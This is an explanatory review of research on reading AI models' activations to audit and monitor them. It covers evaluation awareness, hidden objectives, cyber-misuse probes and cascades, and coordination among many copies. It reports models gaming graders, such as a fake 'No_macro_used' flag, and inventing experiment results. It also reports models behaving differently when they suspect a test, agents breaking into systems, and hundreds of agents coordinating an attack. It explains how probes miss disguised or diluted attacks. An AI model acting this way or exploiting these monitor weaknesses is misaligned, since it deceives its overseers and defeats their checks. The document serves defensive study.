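With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or more, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the researchers count the steering as successful only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, where the researchers could use an NLA for the layer at which the earlier study had located the planning. The replacement may have failed on Opus because its NLA reads a layer where the plan matters less.

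The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the vector may just make the model more likely to write "mouse" in any context, which would explain even the successful half. An edit that does not name the new answer would be more convincing.

### Rewards that the model did not mention

The researchers made such an edit while studying a different problem. Developers train models partly by having a grader reward good answers, and a model can learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task. One example comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the new model's tests published alongside it. During training, the model had to write a script without using macros. It used one anyway, and at the top of the script it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". It wrote nothing about a grader, but the NLA explanations described the variable as a trick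 to mislead one. The false statement is visible in the script, but the evidence for the motive comes from the explanations.

In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a line of code that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but with it almost always gave an even one and didn't mention the reward. The autoencoder's explanations described even numbers as rewarded, raised the possibility of an alignment test, and presented the choice between odd and even as undecided.

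The researchers took the explanation at the last character of the line of code and changed "reward" to "penalty". They built a steering vector from this edit as before, averaged over five explanations, and added it only at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random vector. Every answer was still a number. Since the edit introduced no numbers, the vector can't have worked by promoting a word from the edit. The model must have combined the altered information with the request.

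This is the best evidence in the study that an explanation can describe something a model uses. But it covers only one claim, which a reader of the system prompt could have made. The researchers did not check whether editing the more interesting statements, about a suspected test and an open choice, would also change the behaviour. A random vector is a weaker control than an equally large edit to some irrelevant part of the explanation. The behaviour also changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

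### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in real use. Anthropic calls this recognition evaluation awareness. Models sometimes write that a situation looks like a test, but they could also represent it as one without saying so. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

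Because nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, the researchers measured how often NLA explanations mentioned testing, then changed conditions that should make the belief more or less likely. From each transcript, they took 50 random tokens of the model's responses, excluding tool calls, and had the NLA explain each one. A language model graded whether each explanation referred to a test or benchmark. For example, "Consistent with swebench task format" counted, while "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not. A transcript counted if at least one of its 50 explanations did.

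Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. This shows that the grader classified the explanations accurately, but not that the explanations were true. The agreement rate is also too low to validate the counts for whole transcripts, because if the grader wrongly flagged 3% of explanations and its errors were independent, 78% of transcripts would contain at least one false flag. Results from real use are more reassuring. The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports a rate below 1% on ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

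The researchers treated the 4% rate from Claude Code as a rough noise level. Ten of the 16 evaluations, seven for alignment and nine for capabilities, had a rate above 5%. In seven of these ten, the model never voiced any awareness. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Both are well above the noise level, though rates just above 5% can't be distinguished from it.

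This comparison between evaluations and real use was the first of three manipulations. In another, the researchers steered the model. They subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those for a matching prompt that said the model was being tested, then added the difference at every layer, at about a tenth of the usual length of an activation. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards awareness of being tested raised the NLA measure and steering away lowered it, including on multiple-choice tests where the model never voiced awareness. In older transcripts from the Opus 4.6 audit, the measure fell step by step as steering away from awareness grew stronger on the three alignment tests where it had not started near zero.

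In the remaining manipulation, Claude rewrote the user prompts from eleven of the evaluations to make them more realistic. For instance, it turned a formal multiple-choice question about a chemical compound into a casual message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

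All three results fit the idea that the NLA detects the model's own suspicion, but each has another possible explanation. Benchmark questions look unlike ordinary requests, and the verbalizer began as a copy of Claude, so it might recognise a benchmark's format even where the target drew no conclusion from it. The realistic versions remove the same cues, so this explanation could apply to them too. Steering avoids this problem because it does not alter the prompt, but the vector was added to every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may partly have been describing the vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer with a single activation is poorly placed to draw its own conclusions, though they call this speculation.

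They also considered asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. But the model could then put together clues that it had not combined at the time, or it could lie. There is some evidence that models might lie. In an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers to follow-up questions. The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes might also avoid both problems.

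### Why the awareness figures are only relative

A rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean that the model put the chance of a test at 26%, or that it was aware in exactly 26% of cases. The figure depends on how many tokens the researchers happened to sample. If a share $p$ of a transcript's explanations mentions a test, and $n$ tokens are sampled independently, the chance of flagging the transcript is

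$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, using 10 tokens would flag about 10% of such transcripts, 50 tokens about 40%, and 200 tokens about 87%, even though the model's state would be the same each time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their rule of one in 50 arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions.

The blackmail test shows that the NLA measure can also miss awareness completely. This was the only evaluation where the model voiced awareness in more than 5% of transcripts, and the NLA measure was lower than the spoken rate. Sampling is part of the reason, because responses run to thousands of tokens and the model voices its suspicion in only a small part of them. If that part made up 2% of a response, 50 random tokens would miss it 36% of the time. But the researchers also looked at tokens right next to the spoken suspicion, and the explanations didn't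 mention it there either. They don't yet know why.

So a low figure is weak evidence that a model suspects nothing. The failure also makes it risky to compare different evaluations, since the NLA may detect awareness more easily in some kinds of text than in others. Comparing two versions of the same evaluation, as the steering and realism experiments do, is safer.

### An audit for a hidden objective

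In the cases so far, nobody knew the full truth about the model. To measure whether NLAs make audits more successful, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model with a known secret, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal why. This secret causes dozens of odd habits, unlike the secret word in the Taboo test.

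The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across runs, it had different combinations of four tools: conversation with the target, an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, and a search engine for the target's training data. To succeed, it had to establish that the target knew its habits were documented reward-model biases. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports using a rubric that the researchers had tuned on 22 reports they graded by hand. They had also changed an earlier study's rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. This change seems fair, but it favours tools like the NLA.

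| Training data open to search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | wins rise from under 3% to 12–15% | no reliable gain |
| All stages | more wins | no reliable gain |
| First stage only | no gain | no reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's summary. In a typical successful audit without training data, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in the reply, and ran the NLA over it. The auditor then found an explanation, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, that described the habit as a known reward-model bias. The NLA helped the auditor connect a habit to its cause but did not help it find many more habits. Even so, at least 85% of these audits failed.

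When the auditor could search only the first stage of the training data, it often looked up "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, so the NLA was mostly a distraction. When it could search all the data, it succeeded less often because it assumed the problem had started in the later stages and searched mainly there.

The sparse autoencoder revealed features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea of reward-model bias. The researchers had trained it on general text without the invented documents. In an earlier study, auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data and failed with one trained on data without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first succeeded largely because it gave auditors an indirect way to search for the documents.

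The NLA also trained on general text, but both of its parts started as copies of the audited model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from the documents. The researchers chose this set-up because it is how they would audit a real model. However, the verbalizer could have mentioned the Oxford study from its own weights, even if the activation contained nothing about it. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to find out what a model has learned, since the copy learned the same things. It does matter for any claim that the target was representing reward-model bias while it wrote the recipe. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to show whether the information came from the activation or the verbalizer's weights.

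The results differed by layer, which suggests that the activations did contribute. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through often named particular habits but did not mention reward models. If the verbalizer had drawn only on its own memory, it would probably have mentioned reward models at both layers. Earlier work with sparse autoencoders also found features for reward-model bias near the middle of the network but not later.

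The researchers also chose the middle layer because of that earlier work, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no such guidance. Most of Anthropic's NLAs for Claude read the later layer and would have missed the root cause here. Some secrets may not appear in words at any layer. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that models with an implanted trigger may be unable to put it into words, even though other tools can detect it in their activations.

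### From case studies to system cards

Reading explanations by hand takes time, so in the months after these studies Anthropic gave much of the work to Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes the procedure, which Anthropic had already used for its July *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5. A Claude-based investigator uses an NLA to search a transcript for places where the model's internal state differs from what it wrote. Claude then groups the findings, and people review the groups.

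For Mythos 5.1, the investigator mostly read transcripts from an early version that monitoring had already flagged as concerning. In one, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well and kept directing the user towards friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but explanations at several tokens described the conversation as a "reward-model scoring example" or something similar. Much later, the model briefly considered in its written reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play or a test.

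In another transcript, the model rewrote a computer opponent for a browser game and stated that one version "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had no way to run code. The NLA explanations described the passage as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". A reader could tell from the transcript alone that the result was false. The explanations add evidence that the model represented it as invented, which would make it more than an honest mistake.

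Other groups included cases where the model left out a caveat that it represented as important, and cases where it seemed to have decided on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. Anthropic saw no sign of significant misalignment in any of them. The findings come from flagged transcripts and from an investigator told to look for discrepancies, so they don't show how common these behaviours are. Claude models also did nearly all the work before the human review, including writing the explanations, and could share the same blind spots.

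Anthropic has been careful with this kind of evidence when the stakes were high. During one of the security incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while writing that it was in a simulation. Analyses of its activations only "weakly suggested" that its statements might not match its internal state, and Anthropic does not specifically say that these analyses used NLAs. Researchers learned more by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous.

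The measure of evaluation awareness has changed too. In June, the card for Mythos 5 introduced more detailed measurements, and Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading were both significant and not always voiced. Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines its card. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires the readings to connect the awareness to a concrete choice by the model, so a mention of testing is no longer enough. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

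The new score is closer to what overseers want to know, but it requires more from the readings. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that NLA explanations almost never described the causal link between part of a prompt and a model's behaviour. The comparison also assumes that the tools work equally well on all four models. As cheema objects, Anthropic says little about how, or how much, awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test could get the same score as one that ignores a safety rule because nothing seems real to it.

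A behavioural experiment can measure the effect without reading activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Peralice also told the models outright that they were in a test, so the experiment can't show how often an unspoken suspicion has the same effect.

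## Google's Gemini probes and the cost of reading many copies

Auditors can spend hours on a few suspicious transcripts. A model in public use is harder to watch, because its developer may run thousands of copies at once, all with the same weights but each with its own conversation. A common objection is that reading activations can't work at this scale. It combines four claims:

- Reading every copy costs too much.
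- The reader's errors add up until nobody can use its alarms.
- Copies in different situations drift apart, so a reader trained on some of them misreads others.
- Groups of copies can do things that no single copy's activations show.

Even a monitor that read individual copies perfectly would have trouble with group behaviour, so the claim about group behaviour needs separate evidence. The other three claims can be checked against monitors that companies have already built.

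The main reply to the objection is that copies share their weights. The same text produces almost the same activations in all of them, so one trained reader can serve every copy. If training the reader costs $T$ and reading one conversation costs $r$, then reading $N$ conversations costs

$$C = T + N r$$

The 576 chip-hours that went into the NLA for Gemma 3 27B would have been the same whether Gemma ran as ten copies or ten million. Only the compute for running the NLA grows with the number of copies, and it grows in proportion to the compute for running the copies themselves. If reading adds 1% to the compute for one conversation, it adds 1% to the compute for ten million. The important quantity is therefore $r$ relative to the compute for the conversation itself.

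### What it costs to read one reply

A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B takes about 16,000 operations per token, two for each of the activation's 8,192 numbers. The model itself takes about 140 billion, or roughly two per weight. It computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds about a ten-millionth to the computation.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that linear probes detected jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the model's size. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. The probes matched medium-sized language models while using about a millionth of the compute. But at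 a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

An NLA is at the other extreme. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it writes about 500 tokens for each activation it explains. Reading a 1,000-token reply in full therefore means writing

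$$1{,}000 \times 500 = 500{,}000 \text{ tokens},$$

or 500 times as much text as the reply. Sampling 50 tokens, as in the tests of evaluation awareness, reduces this to 25,000 tokens, which is still 25 times the length of the reply. Sampling can also miss what matters, as it seems to have done in the blackmail test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of even a single transcript if it is longer than about 10,000 tokens.

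So the objection about cost applies to using an NLA on everything, but not to using probes. Google has tested on one of its own models whether probes are also accurate enough to be useful.

### Why probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a user's input. Google has since used the findings in probes for the public versions of Gemini.

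The researchers trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them single short prompts. Gemini's users can also submit entire code repositories, so some test prompts were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. A standard linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts.

The reason is simple arithmetic. A probe produces a score for every token and has to combine them into one. The linear probe takes the average over all $n$ tokens:

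$$s = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot h_j$$

Suppose a probe averages its scores across all tokens and flags a prompt if the average is above zero. Each token of a ten-token harmful request scores 8, and each harmless token scores −1. With ten harmless tokens around the request, the average is 3.5 and the probe flags the prompt. With 900,000 harmless tokens, the average is about −1 and the probe misses the request.

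An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but enough harmless tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones. If a harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the ten harmful tokens have 99.9% of the total weight in the short prompt but only about 1% in the long one, so the score falls from almost 8 to −0.9. In the tests, an attention probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts.

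The researchers' MultiMax design takes the highest score instead of an average. A small network first turns each activation into a vector $y_j$. The probe then has several heads, each with its own learned weights $v_k$, and adds up the highest score that each head finds anywhere in the prompt:

$$s = \sum_{k} \max_{j}\,(v_k \cdot y_j)$$

Harmless text can no longer dilute the score, since a token that scores 8 counts as 8 however long the prompt is. But a maximum is sensitive to flukes. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores high, a prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine such tokens. MultiMax probes missed almost no long attacks, but the best of them wrongly flagged 8% of harmless long prompts and the worst flagged 82%.

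For most of their further experiments, the researchers chose a compromise they call a max of rolling means. It computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. In the invented example, with equal weights, a window with one stray 8 and nine scores of −1 averages −0.1 and raises no alarm, while the window of ten harmful tokens still averages 8.

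| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Max of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
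| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

An ordinary attention probe also works if its training data include long prompts. But a million activations per prompt don't fit into the chips' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. Running more copies would not increase this cost, but the researchers wanted to try many designs. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search through about 2,500 designs. It also arrived at designs that take a maximum over tokens.

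To calculate the weighted error in the last column, the researchers count a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all users are harmless. A classifier can therefore have a weighted error below 3% and still miss two fifths of the disguised attacks.

### Sending the uncertain cases to a language model

Gemini 2.5 Flash is somewhat more accurate than the probe when it reads the prompt as text, but it costs more than 10,000 times as much. A cascade uses both. The probe decides the clear cases, and the language model sees only the rest. With two thresholds, $t_0$ and $t_1$, the rule for a probe score $s$ is

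$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le t_0 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } t_0 < s < t_1 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge t_1 \end{cases}$$

Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model, which costs more. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade sending about 8% of cases to Flash made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly 1/50 of its cost.

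These two figures probably describe different settings. If all prompts cost the same to check, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about 1/12 as much as sending them all. An appendix to the paper gives the share for the most accurate cascade as about 3%, which is closer to 1/50. Either saving is large, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because the error bars of most settings overlap.

Combining Flash with a weaker probe can work better than Flash alone if the probe is right in some cases where Flash is wrong. McKenzie and colleagues found evidence of this in their cascade, which averaged the scores of a probe and a language model for uncertain cases. Even a language model with a billion weights, which did worse than the probe by itself, improved the result. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of research papers, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use cascades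 that start with a probe.

The chosen probe missed 42% of the attacks that the researchers disguised by having Gemini 2.5 Pro hide each request inside a story. It also missed a quarter of the attacks that users built up over several turns. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor. Their probes also classify only what the user sends, so the work doesn't test whether a probe can detect a model that does something harmful without being asked.

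### A probe that follows the model as it works

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026), Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, an American AI company, describe a probe they built that also reads the model's own output. The probe has about 350,000 weights and reads one layer of the company's Beam model at every token. It summarises the session in 128 numbers and updates them with each token, so the work per token stays the same however long the session gets.

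The training data came from about 52,000 sessions, mostly with AI agents. A language model divided the sessions into passages and labelled over a million of them as harmful or harmless. Labelling each passage lets the probe learn where in a session the harm is, so it can flag a harmful request and remove the flag when the model refuses.

At a threshold chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in new sessions. Kimi K3, a much larger Chinese language model, caught 72.7% by reading the text. This comparison favours the probe in two ways. The probe had learned from labels of the same kind as those in the test, while Kimi had only a written policy and one attempt at each passage. The probe also flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% compared with 7.2%, though many of these turned out to contain something harmful that the labels had missed. The two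 were almost level at identifying harmful sessions, with the probe catching 94.1% and Kimi 92.6%. Besides its lower price, the probe's main advantage is in locating the harmful passages within a session.

Alfano and colleagues also measured the probe's overhead in practice, with 64 people using Beam at once on four chips. Running the probe on one of those chips reduced the model's output by 4.8%, and users waited 385 milliseconds for the first token instead of 288. Giving the probe a fifth chip reduced the loss to 0.6%, but output per chip was then about 20% lower. Both figures are far above the ten-millionth suggested by counting operations, evidently because most of the overhead comes from scheduling the work and holding back each token until its score arrives. Still, losing about 5% of output is a small overhead compared with that of running a second language model over everything.

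An alarm during a session is useful only if it comes early enough. The probe raised its first alarm before or during the first harmful passage in 66% of 2,828 harmful sessions, and after that passage in 28%. It raised no alarm in the remaining 6%.

The researchers then replayed successful attacks that an outside red team (testers who play the attacker) had made on Beam. The share of attempts that both succeeded and escaped the probe fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers had never received feedback from the probe, so this is weak evidence of how well it would work against people who try to evade it. Even without that feedback, at least one attack got through for 16 of the 88 harmful goals.

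### Ten million conversations, a thousand of them harmful

Even a good probe raises mostly false alarms when harm is rare. If 1,000 of a company's ten million conversations are harmful, a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would correctly flag 900 conversations and wrongly flag about 100,000.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 900 | 99,990 | 100,890 |
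| Not flagged | 100 | 9,899,010 | 9,899,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 100,890 alarms are correct, or about one in 112. If the company blocked every flagged conversation, it would stop 900 harmful ones and almost 100,000 harmless ones.

More copies produce more alarms for somebody to check, but they don't make this ratio worse. It depends on how rare harm is and how good the probe is. With 10,000 conversations, one of them harmful, about one alarm in 112 would also be right. The claim that errors add up is therefore true only of the workload.

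A second stage can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a language model reads the 100,890 flagged conversations, about 1% of the traffic, and confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the rest. That leaves 810 harmful and about 1,000 harmless conversations, so nearly half the remaining alarms are right.

This calculation optimistically assumes that the two stages make errors independently. The harmless conversations that a probe wrongly flags are likely to be difficult ones, such as a student's question about a famous hack. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false positive rate of 14% on harmless security questions of this sort. At that rate, about 14,000 false alarms would get through the second stage, and only one in 18 of the remaining alarms would be correct.

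Lowering the first stage's false positive rate helps more directly. Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. At their stricter threshold, which caught 80% of harmful sessions in the main test, the probe flagged three of them (0.09%). At these rates, the ten million conversations would produce about 9,000 false alarms and 800 correct ones. However, the false positive rate is based on only three flagged sessions, so the true rate could easily be a few times higher. Ordinary coding is also easier to recognise as harmless than security work.

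Filtering also makes it practical to use the readers that need more compute. If each conversation contains 1,000 tokens of replies, the copies write ten billion tokens in total. An NLA that explained every token would write five trillion. Explaining 50 tokens from each of the 100,890 flagged conversations would take 2.5 billion, a quarter of what the copies wrote. If the NLA read only the 1,810 conversations left after the more optimistic second stage, it could explain every token in them for 0.9 billion, but it would not read the 190 harmful conversations that the earlier stages missed.

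### A blind spot shared by every copy

Recall figures hide whether a reader misses harmful cases at random or always misses the same kind. With many copies, the difference is enormous.

Suppose that training has given a model a harmful habit, and ten of its copies act on it. The company needs to catch only one of them to discover the problem. If the reader misses each case with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all ten is

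$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001$$

or one in ten billion. Now suppose instead that the reader always detects nine habits out of ten and never detects the tenth. A test with many different habits would give the same recall of 90%, but the chance of missing all ten copies is now 10%. It would still be 10% with ten thousand copies.

This second pattern is likely because the copies share weights. Similar text produces similar activations in each copy, so a single reader used on all of them tends to repeat the same mistake. Kramár and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their chosen probe missed 9% of ordinary short attacks but 42% of those hidden in stories. An attacker who discovers this can hide every attack in a story.

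*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training could make activation oracles unable to report particular concepts, even though linear probes could still decode hidden concepts from the target's activations. Alfano and colleagues also leave open the possibility that models may learn to evade a reader. If one did, every copy of it would evade the reader in the same way.

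If a monitor's errors are random, someone who needs only one success can keep trying. If it misses each attempt independently with 10% probability, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten identical requests will get through, though the other attempts will probably raise alarms. Kramár and colleagues mention this as a reason not to build randomness into a cascade.

A better remedy is to add a reader that makes different mistakes, such as a language model that reads the text. But the language model has to see some of the conversations that the probe scores as clearly harmless, and in Kramár and colleagues' cascade it sees none of them. Having it check a small random sample would help reveal the probe's blind spots. Once the company has found one, shared weights become an advantage, because retraining a single reader fixes the problem for every copy.

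### Whether copies drift apart

Two copies with the same weights can produce slightly different activations for the same text. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. The chip rounds after each addition, so the order affects the result. With three significant digits, for example, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

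*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured whether this matters. Khatri trained 768 probes for simple properties, such as whether a message is spam, on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. He then changed the batch size and the precision of the arithmetic. When the probes read the end of the prompt, only 0.076% of their classifications changed.

The differences grew once the models started writing. A rounding difference can tip a close choice between two words, after which the copies continue with different texts. In the most error-prone number format, a change in batch size caused 25% of the pairs to diverge by the twentieth token. At that point, the probes' verdicts had changed in 12.9% of the pairs that had diverged, but in only 0.15% of those that had not. The verdicts evidently changed because the text did, not because the model represented the same text differently.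 They changed equally often in both directions, and AUROC barely changed. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to these differences because they work on harder cases and use stricter thresholds.

Context is a more serious source of drift. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. To keep the probe from learning which answer the model was expected to give, they included conversations in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave the opposite of the correct answer to every question.

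Lampinen and colleagues then replayed conversations in which a model gradually takes on a strange role. In one, it talks about spiritual energy and ends up calling itself a god. The direction still worked for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it reversed, so false answers looked true and true ones false. In a scripted debate between two copies about whether they were conscious, the readings flipped each time the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect. The researchers suspect that the reversals come from playing a role rather than from a change in what the model knows.

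This is the best evidence for the claim about drift. A reader could give opposite readings of the same sentence in two copies of one model because of what came earlier in their conversations. But training a separate reader for each copy would not help, because the reversal happens within a single conversation. The reader needs training examples from long and unusual conversations, or a way to take the context into account. The study covers only a few conversations, most chosen to be extreme. The effect was weak in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma and strongest in the largest version tested, so it may be worse in the much bigger models that companies now use.

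### Retrained copies and new models

Companies also run versions of a model that they or their customers have trained further. These are not exact copies, because their weights differ from the original's, so a reader trained on the original could fail on them.

The evidence mostly suggests that probes still work after light retraining. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers trained a model to play 30 different characters and fitted a new truth probe to each version. The new probes pointed in almost the same direction as the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. But average scores shifted, so a threshold set on the original model might need adjusting. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that probes for the secret word in Taboo models also carried over between two ways of training the word into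 the model.

Karvonen and colleagues recovered secrets from altered models, which suggests that the larger readers transfer too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer for NLAs between versions of Claude, but say they did not study it carefully. Most of these tests measure whether a reader can still find a strong, deliberately implanted signal. They don't measure how much recall a safety monitor loses, or how many false alarms it gains, after an ordinary round of retraining.

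*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) tested ways of using only unlabelled text to move linear probes to a different model, whose activations have another format. The simplest probes, with weights set by subtracting averages as in the worked example with eight answers, transferred best. But the paper also found that if the developer still has the labelled examples, training a new probe is cheap and usually better. Training a new NLA for each model is expensive, so its fixed cost $T$ depends more on how often the developer replaces the model than on the number of copies.

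## Detecting coordination among many copies

The objection's last claim is that groups of copies can do things no single copy's activations show. A more general form of this argument applies to any attempt to understand a system by studying its parts.

### The argument from composition

A company that finds nothing wrong in any one copy's activations may still know little about what ten thousand copies are doing together. Similarly, an engineer can know how transistors work, how they make up a processor and how to program a neural network on it, and still have no idea what the trained network is doing. Someone inspecting a computer could confirm that every logic gate works correctly and never notice that the computer is running malicious software.

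AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) bases its argument on the study of complex systems, which can have properties that none of their parts have. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules. The essay is about neurons and circuits inside one model, not groups of copies. It recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which probes read. Applied to groups of copies, its advice would be to measure something about the whole group.

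In a 2022 message exchange published on the EA Forum, Remmelt objects that inspecting a model's internals misses how people and the rest of the environment react to its outputs, and how the effects return to the model as new inputs. Remmelt lists 14 limits of this kind and concludes that no way of inspecting a very advanced AI could keep it safe in the long run. But a monitor that can't guarantee long-run safety, or predict every consequence of what a group does, can still be useful if it detects some kinds of dangerous behaviour often enough.

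Activations are more likely to reveal coordination if the individual copies represent what the group is doing. If two copies have agreed to mislead a third, each has to keep track of the agreement, and its activations may show this. But suppose that ten thousand copies each advise a different customer to sell the same share. The advice may be sensible for each customer and still make the price collapse. No copy has to represent the collapse to give this advice, so the activations may contain no sign of it.

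AI agents have already coordinated deliberately on a large scale. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the independent evaluator METR, roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators worked mainly from messages and transcripts, so the report doesn't show whether the agents' activations would have revealed the coordination.

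### Adding up weak signals

A group can be easier to detect than any of its members. Suppose that a probe gives each of ten copies a suspicion score, scaled so that honest copies average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. All ten copies score 1. About 16% of honest copies score at least that high, so none of the ten is suspicious alone. But if the scores are independent, the sum of $n$ honest scores has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{n}$, and the combined score is

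$$z = \frac{s_1 + \dots + s_n}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 3.16$$

Only about one honest group in 1,300 would score that high.

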